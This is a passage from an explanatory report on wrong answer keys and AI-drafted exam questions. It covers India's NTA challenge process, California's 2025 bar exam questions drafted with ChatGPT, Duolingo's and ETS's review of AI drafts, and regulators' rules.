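India's National Testing Agency (NTA), which runs entrance exams for millions of students, publishes a provisional answer key and invites candidates to challenge it, whereas most licensing bodies keep their keys secret. A challenge costs 200 rupees (about $2) per question, and the agency refunds the fee if its experts agree. The agency says that the fee discourages frivolous challenges and that one successful challenge changes the key for every candidate (The New Indian Express, *NTA says answer key challenge designed to be fair to all students*, 2026).

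In June 2026, more than two million people took the NEET-UG, the entrance exam for medical degrees, after the testing agency cancelled an earlier sitting. The provisional answer key came out four days later, and candidates had until 28 June to object. They submitted over 10,000 challenges, Lalitha (2026) reports in *Students test NTA with 10K challenges; results likely by July 20*.

*NEET UG 2026 Re-Exam Final Answer Key Released; Four Questions Dropped* (Deekonda, 2026) reports that the final key dropped one question and accepted two answers to another in each of the four versions of the test booklet. The booklets probably contain the same questions in different orders, in which case two questions were faulty, not eight. Sources at the agency had also spoken of a single retracted question, according to *NTA urges UGC-NET candidates to formally challenge alleged errors* (The Pioneer, 2026).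 Thousands of candidates may have objected to the same question, so the small number of changes doesn't mean that nearly all the challenges were baseless.

Correcting a mistaken key changed the results of the same exam in 2024. The agency had accepted two answers to a physics question about atoms because an older school textbook supported the second one. After candidates objected, India's Supreme Court consulted experts at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, who found only one answer correct. When the agency rescored the exam, more than 400,000 candidates who had chosen the other answer lost five marks each (the four they had received plus a one-mark penalty), and the number of perfect scores fell from 61 to 17.

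The engineering entrance exam, JEE Main, has more faults, partly because candidates sit different papers in different shifts. India TV's *JEE Main final answer key 2026* (2026) reports that the agency dropped nine questions from the January 2026 session and accepted more than one answer to four others. Everyone in an affected shift received four marks for a dropped question, whether or not they had attempted it. Khatri's *JEE Main 2026* (2026) reports that seven of the nine were in physics. A year earlier the agency had dropped 12 questions, according to NDTV.

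Those four marks help some candidates more than others. JEE Main deducts one mark for a wrong answer, so when a question is dropped, a candidate whose answer didn't match the provisional key gains five marks, while one whose answer matched gains nothing.

Public challenges let far more people check a key than any review panel could include, and the candidates who lost marks have a strong reason to look closely. But the questions become public, so the agency can't safely reuse them the way testing companies reuse pretested items.

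Challenges also can't fix a paper with too many faults. In August 2026 the agency decided to rerun the English, commerce and sociology papers of the UGC-NET, which determines who may become an assistant professor or receive a research fellowship. A committee had found misspelt scholars' names, garbled book titles, badly worded questions and many questions repeated from earlier exams. The agency concluded that dropping questions after the challenge process wouldn't be enough and scheduled new papers for September, as Lalitha (2026) reports in *NTA to re-conduct UGC-NET English, Commerce, Sociology papers over errors, repeated questions*.

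## What happened with AI-written questions in California's bar exam?

ChatGPT drafted 29 of the 200 multiple-choice questions on California's February 2025 bar exam, which tests people seeking a licence to practise law in the state. The State Bar of California, which runs the exam, checked its questions using expert panels, a legal specialist, a trial run and statistical analysis. It still removed 29 questions from scoring, including six that ChatGPT had drafted. The other 23 ChatGPT questions counted towards scores. The California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026) gives the fullest account. State law required the auditor's investigation after computer failures disrupted the exam.

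### How ChatGPT came to write the questions

Half of a candidate's score comes from essays and a practical writing task, and half from multiple-choice questions in seven subjects. For years the State Bar bought the multiple-choice questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners, a nonprofit that develops bar exams. The Conference doesn't allow its questions to be used in remote exams. The State Bar wanted to offer a remote exam to save money, so it hired Kaplan, a test-preparation company, to write new questions.

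The State Bar and Kaplan signed the contract on 9 August 2024, which left six months to write and check all the questions. The Conference may take up to three years to develop its questions. Kaplan would have preferred to start with the July 2025 exam. The State Bar could have gone back to the Conference's questions until 1 November, but it first tried out its own questions a week after that date.

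The contract specified the seven subjects but not the topics within them. It also let Kaplan use questions from the State Bar's First-Year Law Students' Exam, which covers only three of the subjects. In criminal law, those questions included nothing on the constitutional limits on searches and confessions. In torts, the law of civil wrongs, they only partly covered negligence. Staff noticed the gap in October.

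The State Bar assumed that Kaplan had no time to write questions on the missing topics, so it turned to ACS Ventures, its contractor for psychometrics, the statistical side of testing. ACS had already drafted 14 questions with ChatGPT for a trial in November, and on 30 October a programme director emailed to ask for more. ACS wrote prompts for the missing topics, ran them through ChatGPT and gave the results a standard structure. It did not check the questions for legal accuracy, bias or suitability for new lawyers, according to the State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, filed in April 2025. The filing doesn't specify which version of ChatGPT ACS used.

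The admissions staff didn't tell the State Bar's executive director, its trustees or its Committee of Bar Examiners that ACS was writing questions or that it was using AI. The California State Auditor reports that nobody still at the State Bar can identify who made the decision. Kaplan's contract had rules on AI, but ACS's contract covered neither AI nor question writing. The state's Supreme Court justices, who have the final say over the exam, didn't know either, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Supreme Court Wants Bar to Explain AI Exam Questions* (2025).

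### How the checks failed

The table compares the State Bar's checks with the Conference's usual practice, as the California State Auditor describes them.

| Check | National Conference of Bar Examiners | California, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for writing and checking | Up to three years | Six months |
| Panel review | Committees of legal experts | Panels chosen without documented criteria |
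| Legal accuracy | Two independent specialists per subject, 14 in all | One expert for all seven subjects |
| Pretesting | Every question, before it counts | 35 of 200 questions |
| Unscored questions | 25, chosen before the exam | 29, chosen after the exam |

Staff found most of the panellists through their own contacts. The panellists were mainly law school staff and recently licensed lawyers, and they reviewed every question without knowing who had written it. The expert then edited the questions in eight batches, except for 23 from the November trial. There had been no time to review those before the trial, and staff later left them unedited because any change would have made their trial results useless for comparison.

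The best 35 of the 49 questions in the trial went into the exam. These were 11 of the 14 ChatGPT questions and 24 of Kaplan's 35, so ChatGPT's did at least as well at this stage. The other 165 questions in the exam had no trial.

Twelve days before the exam, the expert looked at all 200 questions. He found 60 that needed small corrections and another six that might be legally wrong. Staff changed none of them, because they had already printed the materials and uploaded the questions to the exam software. They removed the six from scoring after the exam, but candidates had already spent time on them.

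Four of these six questions had passed the same expert's first review. The other two had not been through that review, but both were among the best performers in the November trial. This fits the earlier finding that good statistics don't prove an answer key is right. On one of the six, a contracts question, 40% of candidates chose C and 22% chose A. The State Bar lists 62% as correct, so it seems to have accepted both answers.

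None of the six questions with errors came from ChatGPT. Kaplan wrote four, and two came from the first-year exam. This is only weak evidence that ChatGPT got the law right more often than the other sources. If six errors were spread at random among 200 questions, there would be about a 39% chance that none fell among the 29 ChatGPT questions.

The panels had found problems in 17 of the 29 questions that the State Bar later removed, or 59%. The auditor treats this as a sign that the review worked poorly, but the figure doesn't measure how many faults the panels caught, because eight of the 29 had no statistical problem and the State Bar removed some questions partly to balance the subjects. One removed property question had a discrimination of 0.30, well above the State Bar's target of 0.10. The 59% also needs to be compared with the rate for the questions that stayed in. If the panels had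 objected to 59% of those too, their objections would not have helped predict which questions would fail.

The Conference's process looks much stronger on paper, but the Conference doesn't publish statistics on its questions, so outsiders can't compare how many bad questions get through each process.

### Results by author

After the exam, ACS flagged questions that were too easy or too hard, that did not separate strong candidates from weak ones well, or that had fewer than three options that at least 5% of candidates chose. The table combines ACS's analysis, published in the State Bar of California's *Appendix of Exhibits*, with the State Bar's April filing.

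| | ChatGPT, prompted by ACS | Kaplan | First-year exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the exam | 29 | 117 | 54 |
| Flagged for performance | 13 (45%) | 19 (16%) | 8 (15%) |
| Negative discrimination | 6 (21%) | 9 (8%) | 2 (4%) |
| Removed from scoring | 6 (21%) | 17 (15%) | 6 (11%) |
| Possible legal errors | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Average difficulty (p) | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Average discrimination | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

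ACS flagged 45% of the ChatGPT questions, but there were only 29 of them, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 28% to 62%. It flagged 16% of the questions from the other two sources combined (27 of 171), with an interval from 11% to 22%. If ChatGPT's questions were no more likely to have problems than the others, a gap this large would appear in about one in 1,000 exams.

The evidence for a difference in removal rates is much weaker. The State Bar removed 21% of ChatGPT's questions (interval 10% to 38%) and 13% of the other questions. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 39% of the time.

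Six of the 29 ChatGPT questions and 11 of the other 171 had negative discrimination, meaning that stronger candidates were less likely than weaker ones to choose the keyed answer. This can be a sign that the key is wrong. A gap this large between the two groups of questions would occur by chance about 2% of the time. On one of the six, a criminal law question, 28% of candidates chose the keyed answer and 58% chose another option. The published figures don't show which option the strongest candidates preferred, so outsiders can't tell how many of the six keys, if any, were wrong.

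The number of flagged questions also depends on the thresholds ACS applied. Its analysis gives the targets as a difficulty of 0.30 to 0.80, a discrimination of at least 0.10 and at least three working options. ACS flagged 13 of the 29 ChatGPT questions, but the figures published for each question would put 20 outside those targets. ACS seems to have been lenient with other authors too. For example, it flagged two of Kaplan's evidence questions, although at least three had a discrimination of zero or below. The State Bar didn't publish figures for every question from the other sources, so outsiders can't recalculate the gap between those questions and ChatGPT's under the stricter rule.

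### Was the AI to blame?

The difference between authors came almost entirely from two subjects.

| Subject | ChatGPT questions flagged | Other questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law and procedure | 8 of 14 | 1 of 15 |
| Torts | 4 of 7 | 7 of 21 |
| All other subjects | 1 of 8 | 19 of 135 |

Outside criminal law and torts, ACS flagged ChatGPT's eight questions about as often as questions from other sources. But those eight had probably been tested in the November trial, for which ACS had drafted two questions in each subject. Most of ChatGPT's questions in criminal law and torts were added later, to fill the gap in topics, and were not tested. The similar rate in the other subjects may therefore be due to the trial removing ChatGPT's bad questions, rather than to ChatGPT being good at those subjects.

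The comparison within criminal law is also imperfect. ACS wrote questions there because the first-year exam didn't cover searches, confessions and related topics, so ChatGPT's questions and the human-written ones largely tested different parts of the law, some of which may be harder to test well.

The question writers also worked under different conditions. A team of lawyers wrote Kaplan's questions, which went through several rounds of review before the State Bar saw them. Kaplan then revised them in response to the panels' comments. Nobody at ACS checked the law in ChatGPT's drafts, and ACS wrote most of them at the end of an already rushed schedule. A lawyer using ChatGPT might have rejected many of the weak drafts, and a psychometrician might have written worse questions without it. To measure the AI's effect, the State Bar would have needed to have lawyers write questions on the same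 topics with and without ChatGPT, then put both sets through the same checks.

The figures show that this way of using ChatGPT worked badly. A contractor with no legal review of its own used a 2024 version of the chatbot to write questions, and some that passed the later checks performed much worse than the rest of the exam.

### One contractor in three roles

ACS wrote questions, ran the panels that reviewed them, analysed the results, and recommended which questions should count. The California State Auditor concluded that this created the appearance of a conflict of interest, but did not report that ACS favoured its own questions. ACS flagged its own questions at nearly three times the rate of the others, which is some evidence against deliberate bias.

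But its decisions still involved judgement. Seven of the 23 ChatGPT questions that counted had flags (30%), compared with 8% for each of the other sources. The State Bar says it kept flagged questions when it needed them to cover the subjects and when they didn't harm the exam's reliability. This is plausible, since ChatGPT's questions were written to cover topics that had no other questions, and removing them could have reopened the gap. An independent analyst might have kept the same seven, but because the analyst was also the author, candidates have to trust that its interest in the questions didn't affect the decision.

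Separating the roles would also have helped with the writing. A contractor hired only to run the panels and analyse the answers would have had no drafts of its own to defend, and the State Bar would have had to find a lawyer to write the questions.

### Why the pass rate nearly doubled

The pass rate rose from an estimated 36% to 65.3% because the State Bar adjusted the scores to make up for technical failures, not because of the AI-written questions. Of the nearly 2,700 candidates who answered a survey question about technical problems, 53% reported crashes and 57% reported freezes. Many couldn't copy their notes into their answers.

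The committee couldn't reliably tell how badly the failures had affected each candidate, so it applied most of its adjustments to everyone. It set the pass mark at 534 points instead of the 560 its psychometrician had recommended. For the multiple-choice section, that meant 114 correct answers out of 171 rather than 120. The State Bar also used statistical estimates to fill in missing answers. Together these changes raised the pass rate by about 22 percentage points. Counting the higher of the two marks on essays that had been graded twice added 5.4 percentage points, and replacing low scores on the practical task with essay scores added another 1.9.

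ChatGPT's questions were slightly easier than the others, but this probably had little effect on the pass rate. The psychometrician chose the recommended pass mark after seeing the results, aiming to match the pass rates of earlier years, so easier questions would have led to a higher recommended mark.

### The critics and the State Bar's defence

Fortune reported that Mary Basick, an assistant dean at UC Irvine's law school, objected that people who weren't lawyers had drafted questions with AI. In the Daily Journal's *AI-generated exam questions caused disproportionate problems, State Bar says* (2025), UCLA law librarian Elizabeth Edwards said this broke with the State Bar's own advice to lawyers, which warns against relying too much on AI. Other critics, writing in the Daily Journal, attacked the decision to pay a psychometrician to write questions and then validate them.

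The critics are right that a lawyer should have checked the drafts before they reached the panels. But having lawyers write the questions wasn't enough to prevent errors, since Kaplan's lawyers wrote four of the six questions that the expert thought might be legally wrong.

When the State Bar of California disclosed the use of AI in April 2025, it defended the exam by citing its reliability of 0.89, above the target of 0.80. Leah Wilson, then its executive director, said she was confident that the questions assessed legal competence accurately and fairly. The high reliability is a strength, but it describes all 171 scored questions, only 13% of which came from ChatGPT. ACS also calculated it after removing the worst questions, and with all 200 it was 0.87. An exam can also have high reliability and good average discrimination even if a few of its answer keys are wrong.

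The State Bar also told the court that every question had gone through panel review and expert review before the exam. That is true only if you count a final look 12 days before the exam, when staff could no longer correct anything. Axios' *California bar exam's AI scandal sets stage for high-stakes retake* (2025) reports that Wilson later acknowledged that the agency hadn't copy-edited the questions and that she learned of some typos from Reddit.

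The auditor wrote that the use of AI "was not inherently problematic". In October 2024 the Supreme Court had recommended that the State Bar look into technologies such as AI to make testing cheaper and more reliable. The auditor objected that staff made a major change without a structured process or safeguards in the contract, and without the people in charge knowing about it.

### What the State Bar changed

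In November 2025 the State Bar adopted generative AI rules that require its trustees to approve any use of AI to develop or draft bar exam questions in advance. This would have stopped staff from arranging the ChatGPT questions by email. But approval alone wouldn't have caught bad questions, so the changes to the review process matter more.

The Committee of Bar Examiners approved a plan in June 2025 to recruit 21 subject experts, three for each subject. Two experts check each question and a third decides if they disagree, under a procedure the State Bar proposed to the court in April. The State Bar also promised professional copy-editing. Panellists must now hold a licence to practise law and show that they know the subject, under a policy the Supreme Court approved in December 2025.

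In July 2026 the California State Auditor still found gaps. It recommended a standard review process for questions from any source, with enough time to make corrections before the exam. It also recommended having separate contractors write, validate and score questions, or at least requiring independent approval and formal oversight. Staff would also have to bring major changes in exam development to the leadership. The State Bar of California (2026) accepted all the recommendations but disputed some findings without saying which.

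Most of these reforms have not yet been properly tested. After the February 2025 exam, the Supreme Court ordered a return to the Conference's multiple-choice questions, according to the ABA Journal's *Audit of California bar exam disaster blames poor planning*. The State Bar has recommended that California adopt the Conference's new NextGen exam from July 2028, possibly with a California section added later. It says it will separate the contractors' roles only if the court asks it to develop its own exam or section. Kaplan's contract, which runs until the end of 2029, was still in force in July 2026.

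## What do testing organisations and regulators require?

Staff at the State Bar of California used ChatGPT to draft exam questions without telling the people in charge. Two much larger testing organisations openly use AI to draft theirs. Duolingo, the language-app company, runs an English test that more than 5,900 academic programmes accept. ETS, an American nonprofit, runs the rival TOEFL test and many others. Both describe their own methods, so their accounts are better evidence of what they intend to do than of how well the methods work.

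### How a reading item gets into Duolingo's test

Duolingo's technical manual, *Duolingo English Test* (Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues, 2025), gives the fullest account. Language-testing specialists first design a type of task and try out versions of it on volunteers taking the practice test. They may change the instructions, the time limit or the number of distractors. Once the design and the prompt are final, a model can quickly produce hundreds or thousands of items. For the reading tasks, Duolingo used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to write the passages and the answer options, though it may have moved to newer models since.

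Suppose a model writes a passage about how a honeybee colony finds a new home, and a question about the passage. In the draft, the queen chooses the site, but in reality scout bees do.

Automatic filters first check for language errors, wording that may be biased or discriminatory, and terms that no test should contain, such as names of specific acts of violence. The bee passage has none of these, so it passes.

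A subject expert then reviews the item and can edit it. Experts check facts as well as writing, because a false statement can distract a test-taker who knows better. An expert who looks up honeybees will correct the passage. But if the key also names the queen, the expert has to change the key too, or the corrected item will have a wrong key.

Next, two or three people review the item for fairness. Duolingo chooses these reviewers from different countries, backgrounds and types of work. They look for offensive or distracting content and for questions that depend on specialised or cultural knowledge. If the bee question used a beekeeping term that the passage didn't explain, they could edit or reject the item.

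Naismith and colleagues describe review checks for language, facts and fairness. They don't describe reviewers answering the question without seeing the key, though reviewers may do so anyway, since it's a natural way to check a reading question.

Their account of the review gives no rejection rate either. A rate alone would be hard to interpret, because a low one could mean good drafts or lenient reviewers. Duolingo probably has better evidence, because it regularly mixes training items into reviewers' work to see how consistently they judge. If some of those items have wrong keys, outsiders would learn more from the share that reviewers catch than from any description of the review stages.

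### Trials and monitoring

Duolingo once added new items to its English test without first trying them on people. According to *Analysis of the Scoring and Reliability for the Duolingo English Test*, a 2021 review, software predicted each item's difficulty from its language. For reading passages, the predictions correlated at 0.76 with the levels experts had assigned. The predictions may be accurate enough to decide which item to show next, but they can't reveal a wrong answer key, because they don't use anyone's answers.

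Wrong keys were a smaller risk then because a rule set the key for most of the automatically scored formats. In a dictation, the key is the sentence the test-taker hears. In a C-test, software removes the second half of every other word in part of a text, and the original text is the key. Such a key can still omit reasonable answers. If the original sentence was "The shop was locked", a test-taker who sees "The sh__ was locked" could write "shed". No such rule sets the key for a reading question with model-written options, so a trial matters more.

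Duolingo (2024) includes both pilots and pretesting in a timeline of item development. According to the 2025 manual, Duolingo also estimates the statistical properties of items before they enter the pool. Neither source specifies how many people must answer an item first.

After an item goes live, Duolingo tracks its difficulty, its discrimination, how long test takers spend on it and how often it appears. Specialists meet every week to look for anomalies. They also check items for unfairness by gender, nationality or age. If an item is much harder for one group without good reason, they revise or retire it. They keep an item with a statistically significant difference between groups if they judge it fair and relevant to English ability.

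Each person sees only a few of the items in an adaptive test, so these statistics build up slowly. The 2021 test drew about 25 items from a bank of more than 25,000. Duolingo gave about 467,000 certified tests in the year to June 2025. If those tests had used the 2021 bank evenly, each item would have reached about 470 people, or nine a week. A new item would then need about 11 weeks to collect 100 answers, the lower end of the minimum that testing specialists often recommend. These numbers are only illustrative, since both the bank and the test have changed. Still, monitoring can't replace a trial, because a wrong key would affect about 100 scores before the data were good enough to reveal it.

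Few people see each item, and two test-takers are unlikely to share even one, so a wrong key can't hurt everyone at once, as it can in a national paper. But test-takers also can't compare answers afterwards, so the public challenges that expose wrong keys in India would be almost impossible.

### ETS and its AI drafts

In *Trust as a Product Feature* (Jackson, 2026), ETS's head of AI products writes that the organisation's own AI system now produces the first draft of close to 80% of its assessment content, including questions and reading passages. ETS uses the system in most of its major testing programmes.

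The 80% refers to where content begins, not how much of a draft survives. An expert may keep every word of one question and only the topic of another. Jackson describes each draft as "a candidate that must earn its way into use". ETS reviews it for fairness and accessibility, and confirms that it works as expected and fits the scoring guide.

Checking how an item behaves may involve a trial with test-takers, but Jackson doesn't specify one. Jackson also doesn't say who the reviewers are, whether they solve the items themselves or how many drafts they reject. ETS has long experience of pretesting and statistical analysis, so its real process is probably much more detailed than this short public article describes. But a university that relies on ETS scores can't judge from the article how well ETS reviews AI drafts.

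### What outside evaluations cover

The 2021 review of Duolingo's test isn't fully independent, because Duolingo holds the copyright and the reviewers relied on published documents, earlier evaluations and interviews with Duolingo's staff. The review found the scoring consistent and the difficulty predictions well supported, but it didn't cover wrong answer keys and it predates the present reading tasks. *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (Burstein, LaFlair and colleagues, 2024) presents the test as a case study in responsible AI, and four of its five authors worked for Duolingo.

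The most critical assessment of Duolingo's English test is *Testing Academic Language Proficiency* (Cushing, 2025), a report published by ETS, which makes the competing TOEFL. Cushing found that both tests provided evidence of general English ability, but that TOEFL's texts and tasks were more academic. She argues that Duolingo's commitment to automatic item writing and scoring limits how fully its test can assess academic English.

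ETS has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on who published it. A company that needs thousands of items will favour tasks a machine can produce and mark in bulk. A task that asks students to listen to a long lecture and write an essay combining it with two readings is harder to produce that way. A test could therefore have a correct answer key for every item and still leave out part of what a university student has to do.

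Duolingo's scores are very consistent. When people retook the test within seven days, their two overall scores correlated at 0.96, after an adjustment to make the group resemble all first-time test-takers. Duolingo scores correlated at 0.73 with scores on IELTS, another major English test. These figures support the test as a whole but, like the California bar exam's reliability of 0.89, are compatible with a few wrong answer keys.

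### The professional standards

American test developers usually look to *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Three professional associations have published it jointly since 1966: AERA (education researchers), APA (psychologists) and NCME (educational measurement specialists). The current edition dates from 2014, eight years before ChatGPT was released. The Standards are professional guidance, not law, though Duolingo cites them as a basis for its own documentation.

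Three of their requirements apply directly to AI-drafted items. Developers should document how they write, review, try out and select items. They should review items through expert judgement, statistical analysis or both. If they use experts, they should record the experts' qualifications and experience, and the training and instructions they received.

Letting organisations choose between experts and statistics leaves a large gap, because an organisation could follow the Standards on item review without pretesting every item. None of the three requirements obliges a reviewer to solve an item without seeing its key. The documentation requirement would still catch many problems. California's panels, for example, would not have met it, whoever wrote the questions, because staff chose the panel members without documented criteria.

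The Standards also set higher expectations for tests with greater consequences. The 2021 review of Duolingo's test quotes the principle that the need for precision grows with the importance of the decisions based on the test.

The three associations have appointed a committee to revise the 2014 Standards (Tucker, 2024, *Meet the Experts Leading the 2024 Standards Revision*). Measurement specialists surveyed for *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* (Zahner, Steedle and colleagues) asked for coverage of AI and automation. In June 2026 the revision was on track for public comment in early autumn, according to NCME's *President's Message* (2026). NCME was also recruiting volunteers for a task force on validity, fairness and quality in assessments that use AI. The task force may produce training and practical resources, which would be guidance rather than a new edition of the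 Standards.

### England's regulator has rules on marking, but not on drafting

Ofqual regulates exams and qualifications in England, where around 240 awarding organisations issue about 11 million certificates a year. Ofqual (2024) took a precautionary approach to AI but applied it differently to each stage of an exam.

The firmest rule is that AI can't be the only marker of a student's work, as Ofqual told awarding organisations in September 2023. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person, so software can't fill the role. Ofqual also considers using AI alone to supervise remote exams unlikely to comply with its rules.

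Ofqual's 2024 paper has no equivalent rule for writing questions. Exam boards can use AI to write them if they meet its general conditions, which apply however a board produces its papers. In January 2026 Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, saw "lots and lots of opportunities" for AI before students sit an exam, such as checking the quality of papers, according to Black Country Radio's *Cause for anxiety over AI being used by students to cheat*. He considered AI too prone to mistakes to be the main marker.

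It makes sense to treat drafting and marking differently, because people can check a draft question for months before anyone sits the exam, whereas an automatic mark may go straight to a student. But this only works if people do the checking. A wrong key also affects every script, including those that a person marks, so strict controls on marking are not enough if the keys are poorly checked.

Ofqual published an updated AI policy on 16 July 2026, keeping its five objectives of fairness, validity, security, public confidence and innovation. BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* reproduces a notice stating that the regulatory approach "remains the same". *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment*, by RM, which sells exam software, lists generating exam items and source material among the uses of AI that concern Ofqual.

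Much of Ofqual's other recent work on AI is about cheating. *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), an advice note from April, helps awarding organisations deal with students who misuse AI. Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), from November, covers coursework and wearable devices. Neither subject bears on whether an exam board may use a model to draft questions.

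International comparisons can cause the same confusion. Qualifications Scotland reports that no country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, permits the use of AI in exams, but this refers to use by candidates, not by question writers. It also reports that countries have no agreed approach to AI policy in education.

### The EU AI Act covers systems that evaluate learners

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts strict duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. In education, that class covers four uses of AI:

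- deciding who gets admission or a place
- evaluating what people have learned
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
- detecting cheating during tests.

Drafting exam questions isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a system that only drafts questions for people to review appears to fall outside the high-risk class. Marking answers is high-risk, so a platform that does both would have to meet the duties for its marking. A lawyer could argue that writing questions is part of evaluating learners, but the Act exempts systems that only do preparatory work for an assessment, if they pose no significant risk and don't profile people.

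The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. Developers should check the date in the current text of the law.

### Comparing the requirements

| | Who reviews an item | Must someone solve it without the key? | Must test-takers try it first? | Disclosure of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
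| Duolingo | Subject experts, then two or three fairness reviewers | Not described | Pretesting is in the 2024 timeline, with no stated sample size | Public, for the test as a whole |
| ETS | Reviewers it doesn't identify | Not described | Not described | Public, as a share of all content |
| 2014 Standards | Experts, statistical analysis or both | No | No, but developers should document any trial | No AI rule, but developers should document how they write items |
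| Ofqual's 2024 paper | No rule specific to AI drafts | No rule specific to AI drafts | No rule specific to AI drafts | No rule specific to AI drafts |

The third column matters most for catching wrong keys. Solving an item without seeing its key takes a few minutes and needs no students, yet neither organisation describes doing it and none of these rules requires it for AI drafts. Compulsory pretesting would be a much heavier burden. It would also create a security problem for national papers that every candidate sits on the same day, because anyone in the trial could reveal the questions.

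### Should organisations disclose that AI wrote a question?

One view is that an exam board should test the finished question and ignore its origin, because a candidate loses the same mark to a wrong answer key whether a professor or a model wrote it. Patrick Coates, who heads the e-Assessment Association, takes a similar position on a trial by the English exam board AQA. The trial gave 203 students a biology practice paper with both AI-written and human-written questions, and teachers and senior assessment experts also reviewed the questions. The association's *New AQA research examines whether AI can write high-stakes exam questions* quotes Coates welcoming evidence of how the questions perform, "rather than judging them simply because AI was used to create them".

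Labels can also distort judgement, and in the Bonn trial they slightly skewed students' ratings of wording. At ETS, a simple label would also be uninformative, because it would apply to most of the content and would not distinguish a heavily rewritten draft from an untouched one.

But the argument from quality holds only if people outside the organisation can judge the quality. Candidates rarely see the answer key and universities see only scores, so neither group can. Jackson acknowledges that test-takers connect trust with fairness and transparency, and that institutions may want evidence of how people control the process. When an organisation publishes neither its error rates nor its rejection rates, information about how it writes questions is one of the few things outsiders can judge it by.

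Outsiders know that ChatGPT's questions performed worse than the others only because the State Bar of California recorded where each question came from and published the results. An average for the whole exam would have hidden the difference. A new State Bar rule requires trustees to approve such uses of AI, but it doesn't require anyone to inform candidates.

Models often share mistakes, so reviewers also need to know which model wrote an item before they choose another to solve it. If a developer later discovers that one version of a model gets a point of law wrong, the exam team needs to find every item that version drafted.

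These reasons support a detailed internal record and a public summary more than a label beside each question. The record should name the model and version, the changes people made and the person who checked the key. The summary can give results by source without revealing prompts or live questions that candidates could exploit. An organisation that believes only the final item matters would make its case most persuasively by reporting how many keys it had to correct after items went live. Neither Duolingo's account of its monitoring nor Jackson's article about ETS includes that number.

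## What happens when unchecked questions reach students?

Staff at Duolingo and ETS review AI drafts. When teachers and students ask chatbots to write questions, often nobody else looks at the questions before someone answers them.

### How many teachers and students do this?

The polling app Teacher Tapp surveyed about 8,000 to 10,000 teachers in England in November and December 2025. Wespieser reports in *From novelty to normal* that half of the teachers who had used AI for schoolwork used it to create quizzes, and 45% used it to create test materials. In secondary schools the figures were 64% and 54%. Since 12% of teachers had never used AI for schoolwork, roughly 44% of all teachers had made quizzes with it.

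American surveys are less exact. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) polled 545 school teachers in April and May 2026. Of the 62% who had used AI for work, 69% had used it for study guides, quizzes or classroom materials. That is about 43% of all those polled, but some of them may never have used it to make a quiz. For *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), Gallup asked about assessments separately. In April 2025, 25% of more than 2,000 teachers were using AI to make them at least once a month.

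It is much less clear how many teachers check the questions. Ipsos didn't ask, and the Gallup and Teacher Tapp reports give no figure. Among English teachers who don't use AI, 35% said it wouldn't save time because the output needs checking. Some teachers also use AI for checking. In Education Week (2025), a high-school social studies teacher in Oklahoma describes using AI to "grammar- and fact-check every lesson".

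Many students make their own practice material. *When AI Meets a Relational Campus* (Smith, Thomas and Cole, 2026) reports 2026 results from the National Survey of Student Engagement (NSSE) for more than 17,000 undergraduates at 54 American institutions. Of these students, 59% used AI at least sometimes to prepare for exams.

That figure probably overstates how many students generate questions. The survey item covers "creating a study guide, practice questions, etc.", and NSSE (2026) didn't ask it of students who said they never use AI. At Illinois State University, about a quarter of students said they never use it. If the same is true nationally, the 59% is about 44% of all undergraduates. At St. Olaf College (2026), a small college in Minnesota, 49% of the 381 students who answered the same item said they used AI this way at least sometimes, and 10% said very often.

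*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) surveyed 1,054 full-time undergraduates in Britain in December 2025 and found that 38% had used AI to summarise textbooks, take notes on them or quiz themselves. False results still put some students off using AI, but significantly fewer than a year earlier. Education Week (2026) reports that 39% of American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork make practice flashcards with it. The National Literacy Trust's British survey, *Children and young people's use of AI to support literacy in 2024* (2024), found that about one in five young people didn't check AI's responses for mistakes.

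### A student practising alone learns the error

Suppose a student revising biology asks a chatbot for ten questions. One question is which blood vessel carries oxygen-rich blood from the lungs to the heart. The student correctly chooses the pulmonary vein, but the answer key lists the pulmonary artery, with the explanation that arteries carry oxygen-rich blood. That is true of most arteries but not this one. No teacher or classmate is there to catch the mistake, and the student may repeat it in a real exam.

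Psychologists were studying how tests can teach errors long before chatbots. In *The Positive and Negative Consequences of Multiple-Choice Testing* (2005), Roediger and Marsh gave students a multiple-choice test and later asked them the same questions without options, warning them not to guess. The first test helped students recall more correct answers. But it also led them to give more of its wrong options as answers, and this effect grew with the number of wrong options they had seen.

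Those students had received no feedback. Butler and Roediger showed in 2008 that telling students the right answers after a multiple-choice test helped them later recall more correct answers and give fewer distractors. If the answer key is wrong, feedback adds to the problem by telling students that a distractor is correct. Neither experiment tested wrong feedback, so they can't show how large this harm is.

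People who already know the right answer can still repeat an error they read later. In *Creating Illusions of Knowledge* (2013), Fazio and colleagues asked people general-knowledge questions and, two weeks later, had them read stories containing false statements. On a later test, people repeated some of the false statements, even on questions they had first answered correctly with the highest confidence.

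The evidence from chatbots is harder to interpret. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practise maths with or without GPT-4. Students who used a plain chatbot, which gave correct answers only about half the time, later scored 17% lower on an exam without AI than students who had practised without GPT-4. A second version that gave hints and drew on teachers' solutions largely avoided this harm.

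Wrong answers may have contributed, but so may copying. The second version was more accurate and also didn't simply hand over answers. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school maths.

### Practice questions can still help

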